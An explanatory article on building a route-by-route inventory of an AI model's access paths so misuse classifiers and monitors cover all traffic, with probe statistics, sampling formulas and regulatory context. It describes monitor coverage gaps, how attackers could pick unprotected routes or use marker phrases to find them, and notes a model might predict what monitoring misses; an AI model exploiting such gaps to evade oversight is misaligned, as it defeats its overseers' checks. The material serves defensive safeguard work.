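Web security engineers know this problem well. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance for software developers, lists *Improper Inventory Management* ninth among its ten main risks to APIs (API9:2023). SC Magazine describes it as the risk from outdated APIs and endpoints that companies leave online.

In OWASP's example, a social network limits how often anyone can guess the six-digit code for resetting a password. The limiter is a separate component in front of the official API. A researcher finds a beta version of the same API at another address, with the same password reset but no limiter, and can take over any account by trying codes until one works. At 100 guesses a second, trying all million codes takes less than three hours. A misuse classifier that runs in front of a model can likewise be missing from some routes to that model.

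OWASP says an API has a "documentation blindspot" if its owner can't tell which environment it runs in (production, staging, test or development), who should have network access to it, or which version is running. Outdated documentation and the lack of a plan to retire old versions also count. The environment matters more for AI models than for most software, because a staging server may run the same model as the public product and be just as useful to an attacker.

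OWASP also advises companies to protect every version they expose, not only the current one. When a new version has better security, OWASP says they should consider whether they can add the improvement to the old versions or need to close them. A developer that installs a new classifier on its latest endpoint has the same choice about its older ones.

### Where to look

No single record lists every route, so the developer has to combine several.

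| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway settings | Public endpoints, addresses and versions | Internal software that calls the model directly |
| Serving logs | Everything that has sent requests recently | Open routes that nobody has used |
| Billing | Paying customers and resellers | Free, internal and contractor use |
| API keys | Every project and tester able to send requests | The different people behind a shared key |
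| Contracts | Retention terms and promised safeguards | Settings that an administrator changed later |
| Feature flags | Requests with a safeguard switched off or altered | Safeguards that nobody ever installed |
| Reseller agreements | Other companies' platforms, and who runs the machines | Products that the reseller's customers build |
| Staff, evaluator and contractor access lists | People who reach the model without being customers | Borrowed or stolen logins |

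The obvious place to start an inventory is the gateway, the software that receives requests for many endpoints, applies rules such as login checks, and passes each request to the right server. However, a company's own software often calls an API without going through a gateway, according to *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025). The guidelines, published by the US standards agency NIST, therefore recommend that controls cover internal APIs as well as those for customers and partners. An inventory copied from the gateway could list every customer route correctly and still omit the routes a research team's agents use.

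The servers that run the model write the serving logs, so the logs should include both kinds of request. An engineer can group a month of logs by endpoint, web address, model version, credential and flag, then match each combination to a row in the inventory. A combination without a row is an unlisted route. The engineer should also look for rows without traffic, because these may be old endpoints that somebody forgot to close.

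The engineer should search separately for flags, the settings that can weaken a safeguard, by listing every flag and then looking for all the requests that carry it. This would have been the most direct way to find Anthropic's contractor gap, since a flag on the contractors' requests caused it.

To check data retention, the engineer should read the live settings as well as the contract, because the contract won't show whether an OpenAI customer has switched off zero data retention (ZDR) for one project.

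Staff access usually needs several rows. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of its internal monitoring from August 2026. One monitor covered most staff and checked every answer with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. For other internal API traffic with signs of tool use, Anthropic checked an additional 0.2%, and it left some employees out. A single row for "staff" would hide those exclusions and a 500-fold difference in the share of traffic checked. These monitors look for misbehavior by the model, not by the user, but any safeguard could be uneven in the same way.

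The inventory should also have rows for outside evaluators. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. The signed commitments would give whoever maintains the inventory a list of these organizations, but would not prove that they follow the practices.

### Choosing the rows

Developers' public lists of platforms are too coarse to serve as an inventory of routes. In June, Anthropic listed five places to use Fable 5, each of which contains many routes: its own applications, its developer platform, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

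A register that separated every possible route would be unmanageable, however. OpenAI's documentation covers 28 endpoints, one general web address and ten regional ones, and six retention settings, counting the default. That makes

28 × 11 × 6 = 1,848

combinations, before counting models. Many of these don't exist, because some endpoints don't work with some settings, and others only store files. But there would still be far too many for anyone to maintain by hand.

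A sensible rule is to merge routes into one row if their requests pass through the same classifiers with the same settings, leave the same records, and produce alerts that reach the same people. The developer should confirm this from the logs before merging. If it doesn't know whether its servers in Japan run the same classifier version as those in the United States, the two regions need separate rows until it finds out. It also helps to list the routes merged into each row, so that an engineer who changes the Japanese servers can see which row to split.

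Rows must not overlap, or some traffic will be counted twice. For example, a batch job from a ZDR customer could go in either the batch row or the ZDR row. The developer can choose either, as long as it always makes the same choice.

### Owners, evidence and expiry dates

Each row needs an owner who will know when the route changes and has the authority to close it. For a contractor platform, the owner is probably the manager who runs the data collection, not an engineer on the classifier team. The classifier team should own the classifier column. If the classifier fails on the contractor platform, two named people are responsible for responding.

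The table shows how to make vague entries more useful.

| Field | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "Platform team" | One named manager and a deputy |
| Real-time classifier | "Enabled" | "Blocked 20 of 20 probes sent with a customer-type key, December 1" |
| Cross-request detection | Left blank | "Unknown; log team to check by December 8" |
| Exemption | "Approved" | "Raters need to see whole answers; ends January 31" |

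Evidence varies in strength. A configuration file shows what an engineer intended, and a log entry shows that the classifier scored a request. A blocked probe (a harmless request built to trigger the safeguard) shows that the classifier can stop an answer on that route. Evidence also goes out of date, so a cell could return to "unknown" if nobody has renewed its evidence for, say, 30 days. People may not like writing "unknown" in a document their managers will read, but it is safer than guessing.

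An exemption needs a reason, a named approver and an expiry date. The date should be part of the flag, so that the server ignores the flag after that day and the safeguard comes back on. With a 90-day limit, the flag on Anthropic's feedback platforms would have come up for renewal three times in eleven months. An exemption could expire on a Saturday night and interrupt a vaccine laboratory's work, but the developer can reduce that risk by warning the laboratory two weeks ahead.

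Renewal can also become a formality, especially if one manager has 200 exemptions to approve in an afternoon. The classifier could keep scoring exempt traffic without blocking it, so that the manager can see how many answers it would have blocked since the last renewal. If there were none, the customer probably doesn't need the exemption.

### Including a cloud company or carving it out

A developer can't collect most of this evidence itself when a cloud reseller runs the model. Auditors have a standard way of handling suppliers in a SOC 2 examination, in which an auditor reports on a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, publishes the rules for describing the company's system in its *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025). When a company relies on a supplier, such as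 a hosting firm, its management can choose between the inclusive method and the carve-out method.

Under the carve-out method, the auditor doesn't examine the supplier's controls, but the company still has to disclose the supplier's role. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, the company's description must include the services the supplier performs and the types of controls the company expects the supplier to have.

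Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests both companies, and the opinion covers both. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* adds that the description must clearly mark which controls belong to the supplier. Linford & Co, an audit firm, explains that the supplier must also provide a formal statement from its own management, give the auditor a letter of representation, and let the auditor test its relevant controls.

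The next table applies these methods to a cloud company that runs a developer's model.

| | Carve-out | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | The cloud's role, and the controls the developer expects, such as running the current classifier on every request | Both companies' controls, each with its operator marked |
| Who tests the cloud's controls | The cloud's own auditor, if anyone | The developer's auditor |
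| What the developer needs from the cloud | Preferably a recent audit report | A management statement, a letter and access for testing |
| Main weakness | The cloud's audit may not cover misuse classifiers | The cloud may refuse |

Carving out is more realistic for a service like Amazon Bedrock. The inclusive method is "not commonly used", as Lorraine writes in *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page for customers of a compliance software company. Under the inclusive method, a cloud that sells many developers' models would need a separate audit for each one, and it has little reason to agree unless a developer makes this a condition of supplying the model.

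If the developer carves the cloud out, it should read the cloud company's own audit report. Schellman, another audit firm, advises companies to check whether the supplier's auditor gave an unqualified (clean) opinion and noted any exceptions that would affect their service. But misuse of a model is not one of the five SOC 2 subjects, so a cloud company could get a clean opinion on security and confidentiality while a classifier for biological weapons was off in one of its regions. The developer would have to ask the cloud company to add that control to its audit, or test the control with probes.

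Both methods also require the company to list the controls it expects its customers to run. For a model, these could include protecting API keys and attaching a safety identifier to each request. The developer can then record how many customers run these controls instead of assuming they all do.

The register should keep a supplier's row even when an audit excludes that supplier. A comparison posted by the US Department of Labor (2022) contrasts SOC 2 with an examination of a company's whole cybersecurity program, in which management is responsible for every control, even if another company performs it. A developer that promises safeguards "everywhere" has made a similarly broad claim, so it should keep the cloud provider's row and enter "unknown" wherever the provider gives no evidence.

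Anthropic runs Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so Microsoft relies on Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic can't leave its own classifiers out of an assessment of this route just because Microsoft bills the customers.

### Comparing the register with the hardware

Once the register has entries, the developer can check whether they account for all the traffic. This is reconciliation, which accountants do when they compare a company's books with its bank statement. For a model, the independent figure to check the register against comes from a meter, a counter on the machines that run the model. The meter adds one whenever the model starts work on a request, and it should count every request regardless of its flags.

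The table gives figures for an invented month.

| Row | Requests, in millions |
|---|---|
| Consumer app | 500 |
| Ordinary API | 250 |
| Batch | 100 |
| ZDR | 80 |
| First cloud | 50 |
| Second cloud | 15 |
| Register total | 995 |
| Meter total | 1,000 |
| Difference | 5 |

If both totals are accurate and the rows don't overlap, at most 5 million requests came by routes that the register doesn't list. More generally,

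unlisted requests = meter total − register total + requests counted in error

The register can overcount by listing a request in two rows or by including requests that the meter doesn't count. If 3 million ZDR batch requests appeared in both the batch and ZDR rows, the unlisted traffic would be 8 million requests, not 5 million. Prompts that a classifier blocked before the model ran would have a similar effect, because the gateway may count them but the meter doesn't.

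Other mistakes make the difference too large. If the software automatically repeats a failed request, the meter may count two requests where billing counts one. The meter may also count test requests that engineers send to check that machines are working. Before comparing totals, the developer has to define what counts as one request and use that definition everywhere. A batch file with 10,000 prompts should count as 10,000 requests, and a job submitted on the last day of the month should be counted in the same month in both totals.

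In this example, the engineers have already corrected for these problems, and 5 million requests are still missing from the register. They break down the meter's total by credential and find that the missing requests all use a credential belonging to the data collection team. The traffic is heavy on weekdays and drops at weekends, which suggests that it comes from people at work. The team confirms that it runs a platform where contractors rate the model's answers. The engineers add the platform to the register as a seventh row, which raises the total to 1,000 million requests.

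The missing traffic was only 0.5% of the total, so an engineer might have dismissed it as measurement error. Comparing several months is a good way to distinguish measurement error from an unlisted route. Random errors should make the register total too high in some months and too low in others, while an unlisted route always makes it too low. Anthropic's real contractor platforms were larger than the invented one, averaging about 12 million exchanges a month, based on the figures in The Next Web.

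Matching totals don't prove that the rows are right. If the contractors had used ordinary API keys, their 5 million requests would have been part of the API's 250 million, and the totals would have matched. The developer would have found those requests only by searching the logs for flags and unusual credentials.

Reconciliation also can't find a route that almost nobody uses, because 60 requests through a forgotten server barely change a total of a billion. OWASP's beta server might have had almost no traffic before the researcher found it. To find such routes, engineers have to search the gateway settings and network addresses for anything that still responds.

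### Traffic that the developer can't count

If the second cloud runs the model on its own machines, the developer has no meter there. It has to use the 15 million requests from the cloud's monthly report in both totals. That part of the comparison will always match, even if the cloud served 20 million requests and left free trials out of its report. The comparison therefore tests only the developer's other routes, where the meter counted 985 million requests and the register listed 980 million.

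The developer could ask the cloud provider for two separate figures, one from billing and one from the machines. It could also negotiate the right to have an auditor inspect the provider's records. Either would be better than trusting a single number, though the developer would still rely on the provider's equipment.

Intermediaries create a different problem. A company may buy ordinary API access and resell it to thousands of people. The resellers that supplied the dating-app studio in Anthropic's threat report did this. The meter counts the requests correctly and the totals match, but the register lists only one customer. The developer doesn't know who the users are or whether the reseller has banned any of them.

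OWASP gives an example of how far access can spread through an outside company. A consulting firm's app gets consent from 270,000 users of a social network, but a flaw lets it collect the private information of 50 million people. OWASP calls this a "data flow blindspot" and recommends that companies record what data they exchange with outside services. A model developer could require customers to disclose resale, then record it in the register. Dishonest resellers won't comply, so the developer also has to look for signs of undisclosed resale, such as one small company sending requests in 30 languages at all hours.

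New routes are also easy to miss if they open after the count. If the contractor platform had opened three days before the end of the month, it would have sent about 500,000 requests, or 0.05% of the monthly total, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary errors. A daily count would reveal it sooner, because the platform would account for about 0.5% of traffic on its first full day.

Making registration a condition of access to the model is better still. The servers could refuse any credential without an inventory row number, so a team opening a new platform would have to register it before the first request. OWASP similarly recommends generating API documentation automatically as part of building the software. The credential check can't cover a reseller's machines, and some engineer will probably be able to override it in an emergency. The override should have an expiry date, like any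 other exemption.

Routes also close, as when OpenAI shut down its Videos API on September 24, 2026. When a route closes, the developer should keep its row in the inventory, enter the closing date, and send a request to the old address to confirm that it no longer responds.

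## Testing and reporting coverage route by route

With the contractor platform in the register, seven routes account for all 1,000 million requests in the invented month, and the developer can calculate coverage for each safeguard. Its real-time classifiers run everywhere except on the contractor platform, so they miss 5 million requests, and coverage is

995 ÷ 1,000 = 99.5%

Cross-request detection does worse. It misses the same 5 million, all 80 million ZDR requests, 20 million of the 50 million on the first cloud, and all 15 million on the second. Those add up to 120 million, so coverage is

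880 ÷ 1,000 = 88%

Both figures are averages weighted by traffic:

C = Σ nₖcₖ ÷ Σ nₖ

Here *nₖ* is the number of requests on route *k* and *cₖ* is the coverage on that route. The contractor platform has 0.5% of the traffic, so it can't lower the average by more than half a percentage point. A developer could meet a 99% target with no classifier on that platform.

The average can also rise without any change to the safeguards. If the consumer app's traffic doubled to 1,000 million requests the next month, classifier coverage would rise to 99.7% and cross-request coverage to 92%, but the same routes would still be unprotected.

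Since an attacker can choose the route, the developer should also report the lowest value of *cₖ* and the route it belongs to. In this month the lowest value is zero for both safeguards. It is zero for the classifiers on one small platform, and for cross-request detection on three routes that together carry 100 million requests.

If the register includes a vaccine laboratory with an approved exemption, the lowest value will be zero every month, and managers will stop paying attention to it. It would help to report separate lowest values for routes that anybody can join, routes that need approval, and routes for staff and contractors. A zero is an emergency in the first group but may result from a decision made for good reasons in the second.

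### Sending probes

These coverage figures come from logs, and a log can be wrong or missing. A probe tests what a route actually does.

A probe could contain a marker, a meaningless phrase that the developer has trained the classifier to treat as dangerous. A working classifier should catch it almost every time. A probe could also be a realistic question near the classifier's boundary, such as a question about handling a dangerous pathogen that any textbook answers. Realistic probes test more of what the classifier has learned, but a working classifier will let some of them through.

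A probe for the output classifier has to get the model to write something. Asking the model to repeat a paragraph that contains the marker should work better than asking a question it might refuse.

If a working classifier blocks 95% of realistic probes, the chance that it misses three in a row is

0.05³ = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. Three misses in a row are therefore strong evidence of an outage, and a developer that sends a probe every hour would have them within about three hours. Over a year of hourly probes, it would also get about one false alarm on each route, which seems tolerable.

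This calculation treats each probe as a separate test. A classifier usually gives the same question the same score, so sending one question three times amounts to one test. The developer therefore needs a large pool of different questions.

Partial failures take longer to find. If one server in twenty has no classifier, the route still blocks 95% of the probes that reach the other nineteen, and its overall rate falls only to about 90%. To tell 95% from 90% by comparing two routes, the developer can use the standard formula for two proportions:

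n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With *p₁* = 0.95, *p₂* = 0.90 and their average *p̄* = 0.925, *n* is about 435 probes on each route. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there isn't one, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. Sending 435 probes takes 18 days at one an hour, or three days at one every ten minutes.

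Some methods need fewer probes. A developer that already knows the normal rate from thousands of earlier probes needs only about 185 on the suspect route. It can also send identical prompts to both routes, as Anthropic does with Amazon's and Google's clouds. Two copies of the same classifier should agree on nearly every prompt, so disagreements can reveal a gap in coverage. If one server in twenty has no classifier, and requests reach the servers at random, the chance that 100 prompts sent to both routes produce no disagreement is less than 1%.

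For marker probes, the useful result is usually a long run without a miss. If the true miss rate were *m*, the chance of no misses in 300 probes would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *m* is about 1%, so a developer who sees no misses in 300 probes can take 1% as a 95% upper bound on the miss rate. For *n* probes without a miss, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n. This bound applies only to the marker, and an attacker who disguises a request may evade detection far more often. Sending all 300 probes to one server in a single minute would also show very little about the rest of the month.

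With many routes, some will look bad by chance. If twenty routes all truly block 95% of probes and each is tested with 435 probes, the lowest measured block rate will typically be about 93%. It makes sense to repeat the test on that route before blaming its owner.

No single probe should trigger cross-request detection, so the developer has to test it with scripted misuse spread over several days. These scripts are slow to write and run, so there will be few of them and the results will be imprecise. Even if the system catches ten out of ten scripts, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 26%.

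### When the classifier changes

A block rate of 95% applies only to the classifier version it was measured on. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained its biology classifier to trigger on many fewer benign requests. A realistic probe is a benign request, so after such a change some old probes would probably no longer be blocked, even on a route that was working properly. The developer has to measure the expected block rate again for each version and record which version each route runs.

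Classifier versions can change quickly. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said that it could create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although putting it into production sometimes took days. If one cloud installs updates later than another, some probes will give different results on the two clouds. The difference is real and worth reporting, because an attacker can still use the old weakness on the slower cloud until it is updated.

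### Recognition and consent

A probe is useful only if the route handles it like any other request. A reseller could cheat by sending requests from known test accounts to its best-protected servers. An honest mistake seems more likely, such as an engineer exempting the test account because its alerts clutter the log. In either case, the probes would not show how the route handles customers' requests.

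The developer can reduce this problem by sending probes from several ordinary, paying accounts at irregular times and retiring questions after a few uses. An outside firm could hold the list of questions so that the people running the classifiers never see it.

Another risk is that anyone who learns the marker phrase can send it to every route they can reach and find out which ones have no classifier, without asking anything harmful. The developer should change the phrase often and use a different one on each route.

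The developer also needs a reseller's permission to run tests on its cloud. Repeated questions about pathogens make an account look like an attacker's, and the reseller may suspend it. A written agreement should name the test accounts, limit the number of probes and settle who sees the results. The reseller should agree in advance to a year of testing but not be told the date of each test, since that would give it time to repair a fault first.

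The agreement should also require the reseller to send the developer a list of the probes that its system flagged and its reviewers opened. The developer can see from outside that a cloud blocked its request, but not whether anyone saw the flag. The list would contain only the developer's own test requests, so customers would have no reason to object. Privacy is generally a smaller obstacle for probes than for other tests, and the developer can send them under ZDR without reading anything a customer wrote.

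If a reseller refuses, the developer still has that reseller's word, but it should report it as such.

### Routes that produce no flags

Customers' own traffic tests a route far more often than probes do. A classifier that scores millions of requests should flag a few of them, even if only by mistake, so the developer can compare the number of flags with the number it expects:

expected flags = flag rate × requests

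Take a rate of 0.1 flags per million requests, which is an assumption made for this example. The 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms should then have produced about 13 flags. If flags occur independently, the chance of getting none is

e^(−13.3) ≈ 1 in 600,000

A total of zero was therefore a warning that the classifiers or their records were off.

Anthropic's later search of the transcripts gives a rough check on the assumed rate. By The Next Web's figures, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 62 transcripts as high risk, excluding those from red-teamers and Anthropic's own teams. That is about 0.5 per million exchanges, or about 3.3 per million with the red-teamers included. Neither figure is a true flag rate, because Sonnet 5 is not the production classifier and one transcript can contain many exchanges, but they suggest that the assumed rate of 0.1 is on the low side.

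The developer can start to worry once it expects three flags and has seen none, because the chance of that is about 5%. At 0.1 flags per million exchanges, this takes 30 million, which the feedback platforms handled in about two and a half months. At 0.5 per million, it would have taken about two weeks.

The check is much weaker on small routes, where probes are the better test. The hypothetical contractor platform, with 5 million requests a month, would average half a flag a month at the assumed rate. Even if the classifier worked perfectly, 61% of months would have no flags, and the developer would have to wait six months to expect three.

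Probes can also ruin the check for silent routes. If 435 probes produce more than 400 flags on a route that normally gets less than one, the route will never look silent. The developer should exclude the probes' flags from the count, using a list of probes that the classifier team and the reviewers can't see. Otherwise a classifier that worked only for the test accounts would pass.

Flags also come in clusters, because one persistent user can set off fifty in an afternoon. This makes a month with few or no flags more likely than the simple formula gives, so it may be better for the developer to count accounts with at least one flag.

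A route's own history is usually a better guide to its expected flag rate than the average across routes, because a route used mostly by biologists will produce more flags than one used mostly by banks. A new classifier can change the rate on every route. When Anthropic retrained one in 2025 on new jailbreaks, false positives on a set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, whereas the retraining for Fable 5 should have lowered them. If flags fall on every route on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause, but a fall on only one route is more suspicious.

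The check needs only counts, so it also works under zero data retention (ZDR) and on a reseller's cloud. If a route has only one customer, however, even a count reveals something about that customer. In that case, the developer can give the exact count to an auditor and publish only whether it was within the expected range.

### Monitoring a sample

Some checks cost too much to run on all traffic, so the developer runs them on a random sample. A monitor that checks 5% of requests has only 5% coverage, but that may be enough to catch a persistent user.

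Let *s* be the share of requests in the sample and *k* the number of harmful requests that one person makes. If the sampling is random and treats each request separately, the chance that all *k* stay out is (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives the rates at which the company's misalignment monitors sample staff use of Claude. The table applies the formula to each rate.

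| Share sampled | Internal traffic | Chance of including one of 10 harmful requests | One of 60 | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Common coding tools, where the model might take an action with real effects | 94% | Almost 100% | 11 |
| 5% | Answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 0.2% | Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 2% | 11% | About 1,500 |
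| 0.02% | All traffic, though not consistently | 0.2% | 1% | About 15,000 |

Against someone who needs 60 answers for a weapons project, a 5% sample does quite well and a 0.2% sample is nearly useless.

The monitor also has to recognize the harmful requests it samples. If it recognizes a share *d* of them, the developer should replace *s* with *s* × *d*. With a 5% sample and a monitor that recognizes half of the harmful requests in it, the chance of catching at least one of 60 harmful requests falls from 95% to 78%.

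Later stages can lose more true positives. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage of Anthropic's pipeline cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but that it also discarded most of the true positives in two of the company's tests. Researchers then read around 50 cases a week. A coverage figure taken from the first stage would leave out these losses.

Random sampling matters as much as the sampling rate. Anthropic's setup excludes some kinds of traffic, and the company acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of what the setup misses. On excluded traffic *s* is zero, so nothing is caught no matter how many requests someone makes. Mowshowitz argues that every output, however harmless it looks, should have at least a small random chance of being checked. The same reasoning applies to human misuse, since an attacker who learned that a monitor skipped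 short conversations would keep all of them short.

Cross-request detection needs at least two of a person's requests. The chance that the sample includes two or more is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ − ks(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹

which comes to 81% for 60 requests and a 5% sample. The developer could instead pick 5% of accounts and examine everything they do. It would then miss 95% of attackers completely, but would have the whole history of the rest. Sampling requests is better for noticing that something is wrong, and sampling accounts is better for understanding it, provided the customer's contract allows either.

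### A monthly coverage report

A developer could present the invented month like this.

| Route | Requests, in millions | Classifier coverage | Cross-request coverage | Probes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 500 | 100% | 100% | 414 of 435 |
| Ordinary API | 250 | 100% | 100% | 412 of 435 |
| Batch | 100 | 100% | 100% | 415 of 435 |
| ZDR | 80 | 100% | 0% | 413 of 435 |
| First cloud | 50 | 100% | 60% | 391 of 435 |
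| Second cloud | 15 | 100%, according to the cloud | 0% | None sent, permission refused |
| Contractor platform | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| All routes | 1,000 | 99.5% | 88% | |
| Lowest route | | 0% | 0% | |

The first cloud blocked 90% of its probes, while the four routes above it blocked about 95%, a gap too large to be due to chance. If the cloud's records are accurate and the classifier scored every request, the cloud may be running an old version of the classifier. Its coverage is still 100%, so the report needs the probe results as well.

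The second cloud's figure comes from the provider's own statement, so a cautious developer would report overall classifier coverage as a range, from 98% if that cloud's classifier isn't running to 99.5% if it is. The range also gives the developer a reason to press for permission, because it shows how much one reseller's refusal weakens the headline figure.

The developer should decide which results would be alarming before it sees them, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad number afterwards. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 required the company to "prespecify empirical evidence" that the system was operating within the accepted risk range. In the public version of its safeguards report, Anthropic responded with a list of subjects to monitor, including inconsistencies across product surfaces, but gave no figure at which an inconsistency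 would become unacceptable.

The next table lists some suggested alarms and matches each number to a claim in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. The thresholds are only starting points.

| Number reported for each route | Alarm | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier coverage | Below 99.9% without a current exemption | C3: the safeguards stay in place |
| Consecutive probe misses | Three | C3 |
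| Flags, after subtracting probes | None when the developer expected three or more | C3 |
| Probe block rate and classifier version | Clearly worse than the system the red team attacked | C2.2.1.3: the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones |
| Cross-request coverage, or the chance of sampling one of 60 harmful requests | Below the level assumed when estimating how fast the developer bans attackers | C2.2.2: the estimates for bans and other separately tested safeguards are conservative |
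| Time since an unresolved alarm | One week | C2.1: the developer corrects the deployment within a month |

The classifier version matters because of how Clymer and colleagues support C2.2.1.3. Their hypothetical developer updates its classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly discovered jailbreaks. The red team faces updates at least that often, so the test is slightly harder than real life. If a cloud gets each update a week late, attackers there face weaker safeguards than the red team did, and the red team's hours no longer give a cautious estimate.

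C2.2.2 depends on coverage in a less obvious way, through the time that bans add to an attacker's work. If nobody receives the flags from a route, nobody bans its users, so bans add no time on that route.

Good numbers in every row wouldn't establish the case's main claim, because they don't show that the red team asked the right questions or was skilled enough.

### Evaluation principles

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards. The institute's summary refers to "the deployed system" in the singular, but a developer can apply each step to individual routes.

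1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom. A developer with several routes should say that the requirement applies to all of them, or list the exceptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. The institute separates those that control what people with access can get from the model, those that keep people out, and those that maintain the first two over time. An exempt laboratory relies mainly on the second kind, so the plan has to describe its vetting. Probes and flag counts belong to the third.
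3. Document the evidence that they are sufficient, using outside organizations to gather or assess it. On a reseller's cloud, an outside tester may also find it easier to get permission than a competitor would.
4. Plan regular reassessment. The institute's example of a reason is new jailbreaks, but a new endpoint or contract can change coverage just as quickly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. The institute sees value in sharing the reasons with outside reviewers and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

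In the last step, someone at the developer has to decide whether 60% cross-request coverage on the first cloud is acceptable, and sign their name to that decision.

### What the EU and California require

Neither of two important sets of rules for advanced AI asks for a table like this, though both give developers reasons to keep one.

Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Signatories commit to continuously assessing the most serious risks from their models and to writing a framework that describes how they manage those risks.

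They must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include safeguards that have become materially less effective, and serious incidents or near misses that suggest unacceptable risk. A large route with no classifier could well be grounds for an early reassessment. Each reassessment must cover any times the company didn't follow its framework, and why.

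The Code's introductory principles come closer to addressing routes. Under these principles, assessments should consider the system around the model, including software into which others may integrate it, as far as a company can reasonably foresee this. The principles also cover the importance of working with licensees, which may involve agreements to share information. A developer could cite this when it asks a cloud company for permission to send probes. According to another principle, information about the lead-up to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. This is a good reason to record flags on every route from the beginning.

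But the framework needs only a "high-level description" of the company's safeguards. The Code's commitments on frameworks and on identifying risks don't require a list of routes, a coverage figure for each, or any particular test. A company could describe its classifiers accurately in general terms and leave out the platform where they don't run, at least until it had reason to think the omission mattered.

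Timing also limits the Code's effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's enforcement powers, such as demanding information or access to a model, began on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Anthropic's contractor gap had closed before the enforcement powers began.

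The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is binding law. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they apply safeguards against catastrophic risk, how they review whether those safeguards are adequate before deployment, and how they use third parties to assess them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model.

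SB 53 sets no minimum coverage, and, as in Europe, a general description is enough. Its definition of deployment may also leave out some of the riskiest routes. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving contractors access so they can rate answers for training seems to fit that exception. Developers must also address catastrophic risk from internal use and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments, but the law's definitions don't make clear whether an outside contractor's work counts as internal.

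A developer wouldn't normally have to report an open route as an incident either. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which mostly means one that has caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A route left without classifiers for eleven months, with no known harm, would not meet this definition.

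The ban on false statements could matter more. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own framework. Saying "Our classifiers run on every platform" could violate the ban if some platforms lack them. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would probably protect a company that had tested its routes and missed one. A company that had never tested them might find it harder to show its claim was reasonable. Dated probe results for each route would be useful evidence for either side.

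A developer may also worry that publishing a route's weakness will attract attackers. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they have to publish when this is necessary for public safety or cybersecurity, among other reasons. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.
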